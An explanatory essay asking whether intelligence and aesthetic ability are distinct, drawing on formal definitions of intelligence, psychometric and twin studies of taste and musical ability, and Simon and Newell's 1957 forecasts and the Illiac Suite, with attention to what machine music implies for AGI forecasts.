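# Whether intelligence and aesthetic ability are distinct, and what the answer means for AI forecasts

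## Two meanings of intelligence and three aesthetic capacities

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how far intelligence and aesthetic ability are the same thing. Computer scientists usually use "intelligence" to mean success across many tasks. In an older usage, people show intelligence through music, poetry and taste, so a good sonnet is better evidence of a mind than a won game of chess. The disagreement matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI). An AI-generated song that people enjoy, such as "Rubberz", could be evidence that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close, depending on what one means by intelligence and which aesthetic ability the song displays. AGI means, roughly, an AI system about as capable as people across most mental tasks, though definitions differ.

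### Intelligence as success across many tasks

The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions that psychologists had given and looked for what they had in common. They settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned the phrase into a formula. An agent, in their usage, is anything that chooses actions: a program, an animal, a person pushing buttons. After each action the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. One of their examples is a guessing game. Two coins go up, the player guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins the best policy is to guess "one" every time. With heavily biased coins it may not be, and a player who notices the bias after some rounds and changes its guess will do better. The formula is

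$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2 to the minus K halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. The sum, Υ, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

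The environments must be weighted unequally because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter chose their weights to express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. No program can compute K exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but does not provide a test for it.

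Legg and Hutter apply the formula to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its reward at chess is very high, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. It ranks below a crude learner that merely keeps a table of which actions have paid off. A program that only writes songs is in the same position. Take a toy world of three environments, with invented numbers:

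| Environment | K, in bits | Weight | Song program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the heads in two coin tosses | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Press two buttons in alternation | 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Write a tune that a panel likes | 10 | 0.00098 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.00098 | 0.1125 |

The learner scores more than a hundred times as much as the song program, although it cannot write a note. A real panel of listeners would take far more than ten bits to describe, which would lower the song program's total further. Most of that margin comes from Occam's razor, but the learner would still lead if the tasks were weighted equally, averaging 0.43 to the song program's 0.33. Each additional non-musical task would lower the song program's average. If the other two tasks share the remaining weight equally, the song program leads only when songwriting carries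 more than about two fifths of the total. Someone could argue that music matters that much, but the song program's lead would then come from the choice of weights rather than from the program itself.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thinks that performance is the wrong quantity altogether. Developers can "buy" any level of skill at a known task, argues Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, either by building the knowledge in or by supplying unlimited training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Schematically, each task contributes

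$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and one averages the result over a chosen range of tasks, after multiplying each by the value one places on it. Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains at the start. Experience is the relevant new information that it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the solution goes beyond what the starting system and the best behaviour in training already supply.

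Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two systems write waltzes equally well, at a skill of 0.8. The makers of the song program built in nearly everything about waltzes, so its priors are 0.9, its experience 0.1 and its generalization difficulty 0.05. Its contribution is 0.8 × 0.05 / 1.0, or 0.04. The other system began with little and heard a few examples, so its priors are 0.1, its experience 0.3 and its difficulty 0.8. Its contribution is 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.4, or 1.6, forty times as much for waltzes of the same quality. Legg and Hutter's formula gives the song program a low score because it can do only one thing, while Chollet's gives it a low score even for writing waltzes, because it had to learn little to write them.

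Chollet's definition leaves room for music. A program that heard a dozen songs from an unfamiliar tradition and then wrote passable ones would do well on it. Chollet also rejects the single absolute scale that Legg and Hutter wanted and would measure machines over tasks that matter to people, which surely include music. He does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the broad everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that ARC, the benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles that Chollet built on his definition, may measure aptitude at one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

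### Sonnets, concertos and musical intelligence

Neither definition mentions what an agent feels, which Geoffrey Jefferson, a British brain surgeon, considered essential. In *The mind of mechanical man*, a lecture he gave at Manchester in June 1949, he said he would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could produce a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by a lucky arrangement of words or notes. The machine would also have to know that it had written the work. His condition concerns what causes the work, though people often remember it as a demand for machine art. A concerto that a program produced by luck or calculation would not have satisfied him, however fine it was.

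The mathematician Alan Turing answered Jefferson the next year in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Turing argued that nobody can know that other people feel emotions either, so one should accept the test. He allowed that there was some mystery about consciousness, but did not think anyone had to solve it before accepting the test.

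This is a strong answer to Jefferson if he was proposing a test, since a test that other people cannot pass is useless, but it is a weaker answer about feeling itself. We have some reason to credit other people with feelings because their bodies and histories are like our own, and that reason does not apply to a machine. *Can Machines Think*, a philosophical article that cites Jefferson, gives the example of a machine that repeats "I enjoy strawberries and cream". We would not attach the same significance to these words as we would if a person spoke them, and might suppose that the machine contained a gramophone record. Legg and Hutter side with Turing. They are concerned with emotion and creativity only so far as these measurably affect performance, though they expect creativity, suitably defined, to help an agent adapt to hard environments.

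The psychologist Howard Gardner counted music as a form of intelligence in another way. His theory of "multiple intelligences", as Legg and Hutter summarize it, holds that the components of human ability are separate enough to count as different intelligences: linguistic, musical, logical-mathematical, spatial, bodily-kinaesthetic, intrapersonal and interpersonal. The obvious objection is that Gardner has only renamed musical talent, which tells us nothing new about how it relates to reasoning. Legg and Hutter also describe a rival view, popular among psychologists, in which one general ability contributes to all the others and more specialized abilities branch off below it. On that view, a person can have both high general ability and an especially well-developed musical sense, so Gardner and his critic could agree about everything a particular violinist can do.

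However we define intelligence, it is a factual question whether musical and other abilities are correlated. Gardner's theory, taken at face value, does not support forecasters who are excited by machine music. If musical intelligence is separate, a machine that has it has one intelligence out of seven, and its songs are no evidence about the other six.

### Production, taste and experience

"Aesthetic ability" covers at least three capacities, and arguments about machine art go wrong when they switch from one to another.

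*Aesthetic production* is making songs, pictures, poems or stories that people value. *Taste* is the ability to judge which works are better, and researchers can measure it by how closely a person agrees with experts or with a consensus. *Aesthetic experience* is being moved by a work or feeling its beauty. Jefferson demanded production that comes from aesthetic experience. A music chart measures only production. A good critic may have a lot of taste and aesthetic experience without ever having written music.

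The production and the taste behind a work can come from different sources. In *AI-aesthetics and the Anthropocentric Myth of Creativity*, Arielli and Manovich describe a 2019 project in which an AI system running on a smartphone "finished" Schubert's Unfinished Symphony. The system generated melodies and a human composer picked the best, so much of the taste in the result was the composer's. To judge whether a machine deserves credit for a successful song, we need to know how many songs it made and who rejected the others.

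Even production is ambiguous, because people can value a work for itself or for who made it and how. Arielli and Manovich describe a 1966 experiment in which the public found a computer-generated picture in the style of Piet Mondrian more pleasing than the real Mondrian. The programmers had imitated the look of the finished painting but had not retraced the path by which Mondrian arrived at abstraction. Arielli and Manovich think that path, with its place in the history of painting, is a large part of what we admire. A viewer who knows the maker may therefore value a work differently from one who does not. *Artificial Creativity and General Intelligence* (Moruzzi, 2020) reports a 2019 survey of 203 people at the University of Nottingham, in which about 90 per cent said they would buy a painting by a person over one by an AI system, and 93 per cent said the same of a music album. These answers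 reflect a preference about makers as much as about pictures or music. To measure how people value the work itself, researchers use blind tests, in which the judges do not know whether a person or a machine made it.

The same survey asked people to explain how likely they thought AI was to replace artists within ten years. Most of the answers were sceptical, and the reasons Moruzzi lists include that machines lack feelings and cannot evaluate their own work. In the terms used here, those who gave these reasons were denying that machines have aesthetic experience and taste. As Moruzzi points out, the survey's respondents were a small group drawn largely from universities, and their answers are evidence only about attitudes to machines.

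### Three senses of "distinct"

"Intelligence and aesthetic ability are distinct" may be a claim about what the words mean, about people, or about what engineers can build. These claims are easy to confuse because the same sentence expresses all three.

The claim about meaning is the weakest, because two concepts can differ in meaning and still apply to exactly the same things. For example, "has three equal sides" and "has three equal angles" mean different things, but every triangle that has one property has the other. So the difference in meaning between "writes moving songs" and "succeeds at many tasks" proves little about whether the two abilities are distinct.

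The claim about people is statistical. In a large group, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the factor that accounts for these positive correlations is called *g*, for general intelligence. If musical ability and taste correlate with *g*, they are not fully distinct from it in people. If some people have one ability but are weak in or lack another, which psychologists call a dissociation, the two abilities are distinct at least in those people.

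Forecasts depend on the claim about engineering, and correlations among people do not settle it. Chollet uses chess to explain why. Nobody is born knowing the game, so we are right to think a person who plays it well is intelligent. That person must have used a general ability to learn, and could have learned many other things in the same way. A chess program may have reached the same skill by shortcuts unrelated to human thought, and its makers found that what they had built did not generalize beyond similar board games. General abilities let a person master chess, but in Chollet's words "there is no clear path from the specific to the general". He makes a similar point about *g* by comparing it to physical fitness. Scores at running, swimming and sit-ups would also correlate because of how human bodies are put together, but that would not show that a fit person could cope on the surface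 of Venus.

A task is *AI-complete* if only a system with human-level general intelligence could do it. If songwriting is AI-complete, nobody could build a good songwriting machine without also building general intelligence. In the 1970s many people thought something close to this about chess.

### From art to general intelligence, and back

Forecasters who connect the two abilities reason in one of two directions. The inference from art to general intelligence, in its strict form, runs like this:

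1. A machine has produced songs that people value.
2. Only a system with general intelligence could produce such songs.
3. Therefore the machine has general intelligence.

The argument is valid, so its success depends on premise 2, the claim that songwriting is AI-complete. Human songwriters are not evidence for this premise, for the reason Chollet gives about chess players. Arielli and Manovich describe a similar case in painting, where a Princeton student in 2020 trained a program to produce traditional Chinese landscapes that viewers took for human work. Nobody would say that her program had reached human-level intelligence.

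Few forecasters need the strict form. A more careful forecaster will treat the song as evidence that raises the probability of AGI arriving soon, and then ask by how much. Suppose she gives a 20 per cent chance to AGI within ten years, which is odds of 1 to 4. If a machine hit is twice as likely when AGI is that near as when it is not, her odds double to 1 to 2 and her probability rises to 33 per cent. If the hit is equally likely either way, her probability should stay at 20 per cent. The more plausible it is that engineers could produce the song by an easy method, available whether or not general intelligence was near, the less the song should raise her estimate.

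The opposite inference, from general intelligence to art, is that a machine that can do whatever people can do will be able to write songs, so good machine music will arrive no later than general intelligence. This is trivially true if general intelligence is defined to include artistic tasks. On Legg and Hutter's measure, it holds only for a perfect agent, which would learn to please an audience if doing so brought reward, since that audience is one of the environments in the sum. An imperfect agent could fail at songs and lose little of its score. In the toy world above, a machine that collected every reward except the one for tunes would lose about half a per cent of the maximum score.

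Moruzzi hypothesizes that work on creativity may bring AGI closer, because many of the features AI systems need in order to be creative, such as flexibility and a grasp of context, are also features they need for AGI. She suggests, more tentatively, that the ingredients of AGI may not be enough for a system that people recognize as creative. Her survey can offer only slight support for either hypothesis, since it records what respondents believed machines lacked. The second hypothesis also depends on how audiences judge machines. They might refuse to call a machine an artist even if they could not tell its songs from a person's, and making the machine more intelligent would not necessarily remove that obstacle.

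Sceptics about AI assume, more often than they may realize, that general intelligence would bring artistic ability with it. They do so when they argue that machines are far from general intelligence because their poems are poor. Someone who thinks a machine could have either general intelligence or poetic ability without the other has to give up that argument, along with the opposite one that a good machine poem shows AGI is near.

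## Whether taste and musical ability go with intelligence in people

People who do well on intelligence tests also tend to judge pictures more as experts do and to hear small differences in music more accurately. The tendency is weak, with differences in intelligence scores typically accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in aesthetic scores. A few people of normal intelligence have almost no grasp of music.

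### Eysenck's factor T

The psychologist Hans Eysenck argued in 1940 that good taste is a single ability. He compared each person's rankings of portraits, landscapes, statues, vases, clocks and mathematical functions with the average rankings. People whose rankings were close to the average for one kind of object tended to be close to it for the others. Eysenck extracted a common factor from these preferences, much as psychologists extract *g* from test scores, and called it T, for taste (Myszkowski and Zenasni, 2016, *Individual Differences in Aesthetic Ability*).

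Eysenck believed that T was an inborn sensitivity to beauty that objects really possess, and that teaching and tradition did not affect it, according to Corradi, Chuquichambi and colleagues (2020) in *A new conception of visual aesthetic sensitivity*. He also held that it was independent of intelligence. If he was right, taste would be a clear example of an aesthetic ability distinct from general intelligence in people.

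With the German artist Karl Otto Götz, Eysenck developed the Visual Aesthetic Sensitivity Test to measure T. Its final version has 50 pairs of similar designs. One design in each pair is supposed to be more harmonious and better balanced, and the test-taker has to find it. Eight painters and graphic artists had unanimously agreed on the "correct" design in every pair. The score is the number of correct answers, so someone who guesses will get about 25. Many other taste tests use what *Using Visual Aesthetic Sensitivity Measures in Museum Studies* calls "controlled alteration", in which researchers spoil a work slightly and ask people which version is better.

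People who score higher on Eysenck and Götz's test of taste also tend to score higher on intelligence tests. *Is visual aesthetic sensitivity independent from intelligence, personality and creativity?* (Myszkowski, Storme and colleagues, 2014) reports a correlation of 0.27. Scores on the taste test also correlated equally with openness to aesthetics, a personality trait, and more strongly, at 0.40, with a drawing-based test of how many original ideas people produce. Corradi and colleagues cite this study and a 2018 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Myszkowski, Çelik and Storme as evidence against Eysenck's claim that taste is a separate ability.

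### What a correlation of 0.3 amounts to

The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. Rounding 0.27 up to 0.3 makes that share about 9 per cent. Scores on the intelligence test don't account for the other 91 per cent of the variation in taste scores.

The correlation also gives the best guess about an individual's taste. Someone with an IQ of 130 is 2 standard deviations above average in intelligence, ahead of about 98 per cent of people. Their expected taste score is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 standard deviations above average, ahead of only about 73 per cent. If both scores follow a bell curve, the spread of taste among people with an IQ of 130 is still 95 per cent as large as in the whole population, and about one in four of them has below-average taste.

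The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger than this, because tests are imperfect. Part of any score is luck: a test-taker guesses well or misreads an item, and luck on one test does not correlate with luck on another. The standard correction is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

where a reliability of 1 means that a test contains no random error. Corradi and colleagues report that the Visual Aesthetic Sensitivity Test has low internal consistency, which means that its items do not agree well with one another. Suppose that its reliability is 0.6 and that of the intelligence test 0.8. The square root of 0.48 is about 0.69, so an observed correlation of 0.27 would imply a true one of about 0.39. The shared variance would then be 15 per cent, which is still modest.

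### What agreement with experts measures

A taste test of this kind scores people on how closely they agree with a panel, and it is not obvious that the panel is right. Corradi and colleagues argue that no panel could be, because beauty belongs to our experience of objects and not to the objects themselves. They add that expert opinion is unstable, since many works that experts once revered are now forgotten, while some of today's masterpieces were once rejected. They conclude that the test measures only how well people can tell figures apart according to one particular idea of harmony. The psychologist Irving Child had earlier given a less drastic account, in which people with good taste know and accept their local tradition of judging art and have cultivated this through practice.

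Defenders of the tests reply that scoring them does not require an absolute standard of beauty. Psychologists also use the consensus of experts or ordinary people to score emotional intelligence and creativity, where no answer is self-evidently correct. This reasonably defends the scoring but does not explain why some people agree with the experts more than others do. Test-takers never see the painters' choices, so they cannot copy them, but they could have absorbed the same conventions at school or in museums. If intelligent people pick up conventions faster, or stay in education longer, their taste scores will be higher even if reasoning has no direct connection with seeing beauty.

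An even simpler explanation is that the test resembles a puzzle. It asks people to find a small difference between two similar designs, and intelligent people are slightly better at telling all sorts of things apart, including the brightness of lights and the pitch of tones. Intelligence correlates about as strongly with taste as with the ability to hear which of two tones is higher, a task that involves no judgement of beauty.

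Corradi and colleagues used a measure of taste with no right answers. They defined a person's sensitivity to a feature, such as symmetry or complexity, as how much that feature changed what the person liked. Someone who strongly preferred simple designs was as sensitive to complexity as someone who strongly preferred complicated ones. Sensitivity varied a great deal between people, but showed no clear relation to intelligence or knowledge of art. So the link between taste and intelligence seems to depend on scoring people against a standard, and may not extend to how strongly they respond to what they see.

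Eysenck's claim that taste is general has held up better than his claim that it is independent of intelligence. In *"Taste typicality" is a foundational and multi-modal dimension of ordinary aesthetic experience*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2022) measured how close each person's preferences were to the average. They found that people with typical tastes in images also tended to have typical tastes in sounds. However, typical taste is not necessarily discerning, and a critic with excellent but unusual judgement would score low on this measure.

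### Musical ability and IQ

The evidence on music comes from much larger samples. Mosing, Pedersen and colleagues (2014), in *Genetic Pleiotropy Explains Associations between Musical Auditory Discrimination and Intelligence*, tested 10,537 Swedish twins online. In the pitch test, people heard two tones, one always at 500 hertz and the other 1 to 17 hertz higher, and said whether the first was higher or lower. In the melody test, they heard two sequences of four to nine piano notes and identified the one note that had changed. In the rhythm test, they judged whether two short patterns were the same. The intelligence test had 24 visual pattern puzzles and a 25-minute time limit.

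The puzzles correlated with the musical tests at 0.23 to 0.29. The musical tests correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.32 to 0.42. Correcting for the tests' unreliability would raise the highest correlation with intelligence from 0.29 to about 0.35.

Researchers can study twins to investigate where these correlations come from. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. If one twin's puzzle score predicts the other's musical score much better in identical pairs, shared genes are probably responsible. If it predicts equally well in both kinds of pair, the home the twins grew up in is a more likely explanation. Mosing and colleagues found that genes could account for the whole overlap between intelligence and musical discrimination, and that home environment had no significant effect on it.

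Their model had one set of genetic influences that affected both intelligence and the musical tests, and another that affected only the musical tests. The shared genetic factor has a path of 0.45 to pitch scores, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in the factor goes with a rise of 0.45 standard deviations in pitch scores. The same factor explains 32 per cent of the variance in intelligence, so its path to intelligence is the square root of 0.32, or 0.57. Multiplying the two paths gives a predicted correlation of about 0.26 between intelligence and pitch scores, midway between the 0.23 the researchers observed for women and the 0.29 they observed for men.

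A simpler model, with a single genetic factor behind all four tests, fitted significantly worse. The music-only genetic influences mattered most for melody, making up 64 per cent of the genetic variance, while those shared with intelligence made up 32 per cent. *How far musicality and perfect pitch are derived from genetic factors?* describes a different twin study in which people listened for wrong notes in popular tunes. Genes accounted for 71 to 80 per cent of the variation, which the researchers attributed mainly to inherited differences in hearing. *Music Aptitude, Training, and Cognitive Transfer* reports that musical aptitude was still associated with verbal ability after researchers corrected for general intelligence.

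These results do not rule out a role for schooling, because in a twin study an effect counts as genetic even when it works through behaviour. If a gene makes children more curious, and curious children seek out both puzzles and music lessons, the whole effect counts as genetic. A more basic limitation is that the tests measure only listening, and a person who can hear a difference of 3 hertz may never have written a tune.

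### Creative achievement and the threshold claim

The best evidence on production is about creative achievement, which researchers usually measure by asking people what they have done. One widely used questionnaire covers ten fields, including music, visual arts, creative writing and scientific discovery. In each field the items rise from having no training to having won awards or published work.

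Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, pooled 117 correlations between creative achievement and intelligence scores from 30 studies. The average correlation was 0.16, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.19. An earlier meta-analysis of 17 studies and 5,544 people found a correlation of 0.17. Squaring 0.16 gives a shared variance of less than 3 per cent.

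The link was weaker in the arts than in science, which makes sense if a scientific career requires more of the reasoning that intelligence tests measure. But the earlier meta-analysis found a correlation of only 0.06 for science, so the difference between the two fields is less certain than the low overall correlation. One study that Karwowski and colleagues discuss followed people for about four decades. Among 1,594 of them, childhood scores on a pattern-puzzle test had a correlation of 0.05 with creative achievement at age 52.

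Achievement depends on more than ability. A career in music, for example, takes years and requires luck, money and the wish to pursue it. When researchers measure creative ability rather than achievement, and correct for measurement error, the correlation with intelligence rises to about 0.40. The studies in the meta-analysis also include almost no one as accomplished as Frida Kahlo or Albert Einstein, so they cannot show whether great artists need exceptional intelligence.

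A low average correlation could also hide a nonlinear relationship. According to the threshold hypothesis, intelligence helps creativity only up to some level, which psychologists often put at an IQ of about 120. A related idea is that intelligence is necessary for creative achievement but not sufficient. If so, we should find few highly creative people with low intelligence scores, but many intelligent people who have created nothing. Karwowski and colleagues did not test either idea, because one cannot recover the shape of a relationship from correlation coefficients.

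A weak correlation between IQ and creative achievement among very intelligent people isn't enough to show that there is a threshold above which IQ matters less. Suppose that achievement rises with IQ in a straight line and that the correlation in the whole population is 0.16. IQ varies much less among people with IQs above 120 than in the whole population, so the correlation within that group would fall to about 0.07, even though each extra point of IQ would still predict the same increase in achievement. To establish a threshold, researchers would have to show that the slope becomes flatter above it.

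### People with one ability and not the other

Correlations describe average tendencies. Dissociations are more informative about whether two abilities can exist separately.

Congenital amusia is a lifelong disorder that impairs the ability to perceive music and to discriminate and remember pitch. *Factors affecting pitch discrimination performance* estimates that it affects 1 to 2 per cent of people. Researchers normally reserve the diagnosis for people whose hearing and intelligence are otherwise normal, so we can't tell from the overall rate how often amusia accompanies low intelligence. But such people do show that someone can reason normally with very little grasp of music.

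Musical savants, the reverse case, are people with an intellectual disability or autism whose playing or memory for music far exceeds their other abilities. The evidence comes from descriptions of individuals, who attract attention because they are so unusual. Standard intelligence tests may also underestimate people who speak little. Many savants are better known for reproducing and improvising on music they have heard than for composing. They are therefore good evidence that skilled performance does not require high general ability, but weaker evidence that writing original songs does not require it.

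People with musical anhedonia hear music normally and enjoy other things but get no pleasure from music. A milder gap between perceiving music and enjoying it is common. For *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment* (2025), Bignardi, Wesseldijk and colleagues asked 9,169 Swedish twins how much pleasure they took in music, for example in moving to it or in its effect on their mood. Questionnaire scores ran from 20 to 100, with an average of 71 and a long tail of people far below that.

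Bignardi and colleagues measured musical perception with the same pitch, melody and rhythm tests as the earlier twin study. Pleasure in music correlated at only 0.19 with perception, so people who enjoy music intensely are only slightly more likely than others to hear it accurately. Pleasure in music correlated at 0.29 with a general tendency to enjoy rewards. Genes explained 54 per cent of the differences in musical pleasure, and about 70 per cent of that genetic contribution was separate from the genes behind either perception or the general enjoyment of rewards. Jefferson wanted a machine to compose from felt emotion, which even in people varies largely independently of musical skill.

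Ordinary mismatches are much more common than these disorders. The last column of the table gives the chance that someone above average on one measure is also above average on the other, which would be 50 per cent if the two were uncorrelated. The calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve, so it is only rough for creative achievement, where most people score near the bottom.

| Pair of measures | Source | Correlation | Shared variance | Above average on both |
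|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and visual taste | Myszkowski and colleagues | 0.27 | 7% | 59% |
| Intelligence and rhythm (men) | Mosing and colleagues | 0.29 | 8% | 59% |
| Intelligence and creative achievement | Karwowski and colleagues | 0.16 | 3% | 55% |
| Musical perception and pleasure in music | Bignardi and colleagues | 0.19 | 4% | 56% |

### From people to machines

The twin studies give a reason not to infer from these figures that a musical machine is probably somewhat intelligent. They trace the correlation between musical discrimination and intelligence to genes that affect both, perhaps through attention and working memory. A music program has no genes, human brain or schooling, and its engineers could train it on music alone, so Chollet's point about chess programs applies to it too.

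Abilities may correlate in machines for different reasons than in people. For instance, larger language models trained on more data tend to improve on many tests at once. But researchers would have to measure that correlation in machines, and there is no reason to expect it to match the human figure.

The weak correlations in people also do not show that songwriting requires little intelligence, because a correlation reflects only the ways in which the people studied differ. Nearly everyone in these studies could follow instructions, use language and remember what happened yesterday. If writing a good song requires those abilities, the studies could not have shown it.

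Dissociations between abilities in people apply to machines better than correlations do, because they are counterexamples to claims that one ability requires another. People with amusia, whatever its origin, count against the claim that no system can have general intelligence without musical perception. The savants likewise count against the claim that only a generally intelligent system could perform music well. They are weaker evidence against the claim that songwriting is AI-complete, partly because few of them are known for composing. A savant with a low IQ also still has a human brain and years of experience of other people, which may supply much of what a song needs and a machine might have to get some other way.

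## Simon and Newell's 1957 forecast of chess, theorems and music

In November 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. They included music because they thought composing was also a kind of problem solving. If they were right, making art requires no separate ability, and the methods used to build good problem solvers should also produce composers.

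### Composing as problem solving

Simon gave the talk at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, and it was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions, such as how to schedule a factory. Simon said it had so far dealt with well-structured problems, which have a numerical goal and a known procedure for computing the answer. In most executive decisions, the goal is vague or no procedure exists. People solve such problems with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often help but don't guarantee a solution. Simon claimed that computers could now use heuristics too, and that intuition and insight were no longer exclusive to humans.

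His main example was the Logic Theorist, a program that he and Newell had written with J. C. Shaw to prove theorems. There are far too many chains of logical steps to try them all, so the program used rules of thumb to choose which to try. One can describe composing the same way. Twelve notes drawn from fifteen pitches make about 130 trillion melodies, and the composer has to find a good one without trying them all. Simon and Newell's group at the Carnegie Institute of Technology studied composers as problem solvers. *On fugues and functionalism* (Bell, 2020) describes a November 1960 working paper, co-written by the Chilean pianist Marta Sánchez, on the composition of a fugue. An essay on computational creativity from BBVA OpenMind still defends a similar view, that creativity is an advanced form of problem solving.

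A chess program can check whether it has won, and a theorem prover can check its proof, but a program that searches for a good melody needs some taste to recognize one. Simon's view therefore requires either that someone can write taste down as rules or that a machine can acquire it.

Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful heuristic programs. The only one he mentioned for music was at the University of Illinois, where the Illiac computer composed in what he believed was the counterpoint of Palestrina, a sixteenth-century composer. He said "a competent judge" had told him the result was aesthetically interesting. His evidence of its quality was therefore one unnamed person's opinion, and "interesting" is much weaker than the "considerable aesthetic value" he went on to predict.

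### How the Illiac wrote a string quartet

The music was the *Illiac Suite*. *Experimental Music* (Hiller and Isaacson, 1959) describes the work in enough detail for a reader to repeat it. Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had earlier used the Illiac to simulate long molecules such as rubber by taking random steps through space and forbidding some of them. They reused part of that program to take random steps through a musical scale. They began in September 1955, and a string quartet performed three movements on 9 August 1956. The fourth was ready by the end of November, a year before Simon's talk.

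For the first two movements, they numbered the white notes of two octaves from 0 to 14, with middle C as 7. The computer drew a number at random and tested it against rules of counterpoint, the art of combining melodies. The full set had sixteen rules, some for a single melody, some for notes that sounded together, and some for how several voices moved at once.

Suppose a melody has reached middle C, which is number 7, and the computer draws 13, a B. The difference of 6 means the melody would leap by a seventh, which the rules forbid, so the computer rejects the B and draws again. This time it gets 10, an F. The difference of 3 is a fourth, which is allowed unless it runs between F and B, a harsh interval called the tritone. The move from C to F is therefore allowed, but the computer still rejects the F if another instrument is playing the G next to it, because the two notes clash. If the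 F is accepted, the next note has to be E, F or G, because after a leap the melody must repeat its note or move by one step.

At first Hiller and Isaacson had the computer discard a whole melody as soon as one note broke a rule. This wasted a lot of work. If each new note had an 80 per cent chance of passing, only about 9 per cent of melodies would get through eleven new notes. They changed the program to replace only the offending note, and to erase the piece after fifty failed attempts. When just one of the fifteen notes is acceptable, the program will miss it in fifty draws about 3 per cent of the time. Hiller and Isaacson thought composers work in much the same way, trying notes until one fits and going back only when none does.

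The second movement opens with random notes and brings in the rules a few at a time, so listeners can hear the music become more orderly. The third adds the black notes, rhythm, loudness and playing techniques such as plucking.

The fourth movement uses no rejection. The computer chose each interval, the distance from one note to the next, with probabilities that Hiller and Isaacson had set. In one version they gave a repeated note a weight of 13, an octave 12 and a fifth 11, and so on down to 1 for the tritone. The weights add up to 91, so the chance of a fifth was 11/91, or 12 per cent, and that of a tritone about 1 per cent. In another version the chances also depended on the previous interval. If *x* stands for the weights above, the probability of interval *j* after interval *i* was

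$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{x_j + x_i - 1}{\sum_k (x_k + x_i - 1)}$$

After a repeated note, the chance of a tritone rose to 13/247, or about 5 per cent. After a tritone, it fell back to 1 per cent. Harsh intervals therefore tended to follow smooth ones. A scheme like this, in which the chance of each interval depends on the one before, is called a Markov chain. For the ending, the computer measured the interval from C to each note on a strong beat and kept lowering the weights until only a repeat of C was possible, so the music settled on C.

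The *Suite* is weak evidence for Simon's view of composing. Its fourth movement involves no search, and the search in the others is nearly blind. A few rules of thumb save time, such as drawing only from the three permitted notes after a leap, but none helps the computer find a better melody. The rules detect mistakes, but a piece without mistakes can still be dull.

Hiller and Isaacson claimed less for their work than Simon did. He cited the Illiac to support his claim that there were now machines "that create", while they thought its random choices could hardly count as creative. They called the *Suite* "a laboratory notebook" and said that producing a work of art had not been their main aim. According to *Computer Creativity In Mid-Twentieth Century Music Composition* (Şahin and Çökelez, 2025), Peter Westergaard, who reviewed their book in 1959, attributed the limits of the experiments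 to how little people understood about composing.

Hiller and Isaacson contributed a great deal to the *Suite* besides writing the rules. They chose the instruments, speeds, metre and order of the sections, copied the output into musical notation by hand, and added a few plucked chords. They selected melodies by taking every tenth one or using random numbers, because they wanted typical results rather than the best ones. In this respect the *Suite* relied less on human judgment than the smartphone system that "finished" Schubert's symphony in 2019, whose melodies a composer selected.

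### Scoring the predictions

None of the first three predictions had clearly come true when Simon's ten-year deadline passed in November 1967. Thirty years later, Sullivan (1997) checked which of the four had come true and posted *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* to an internet mailing list.

| Prediction | Closest event by 1997 | Delay after 1967 | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | About 30 years | The official title was not at stake |
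| Discover and prove an important new theorem | A program solved the Robbins problem in 1996 | About 29 years | A person had posed the problem |
| Music of considerable aesthetic value | David Cope's program | No agreed date | Which critics, how much value, how much human help |
| Most psychological theories take the form of programs or statements about them | Computer models of thought became influential | No agreed date | Nobody has an agreed count of theories |

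The chess prediction is the easiest to judge, since few people doubted that Kasparov was the best human player. Mathematicians had tried for about sixty years to solve the Robbins problem, a question in algebra, before software at Argonne National Laboratory settled it. Sullivan points out that the program proved the theorem but did not discover it. Anyone who requires both discovery and proof has to look at later systems, up to the AI mathematics of 2026.

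The successes in chess and theorem proving came within about a year of each other. Engineers had built each program for its own task, so the timing does not show that a single advance in problem solving produced both, or that both relied on the same ability.

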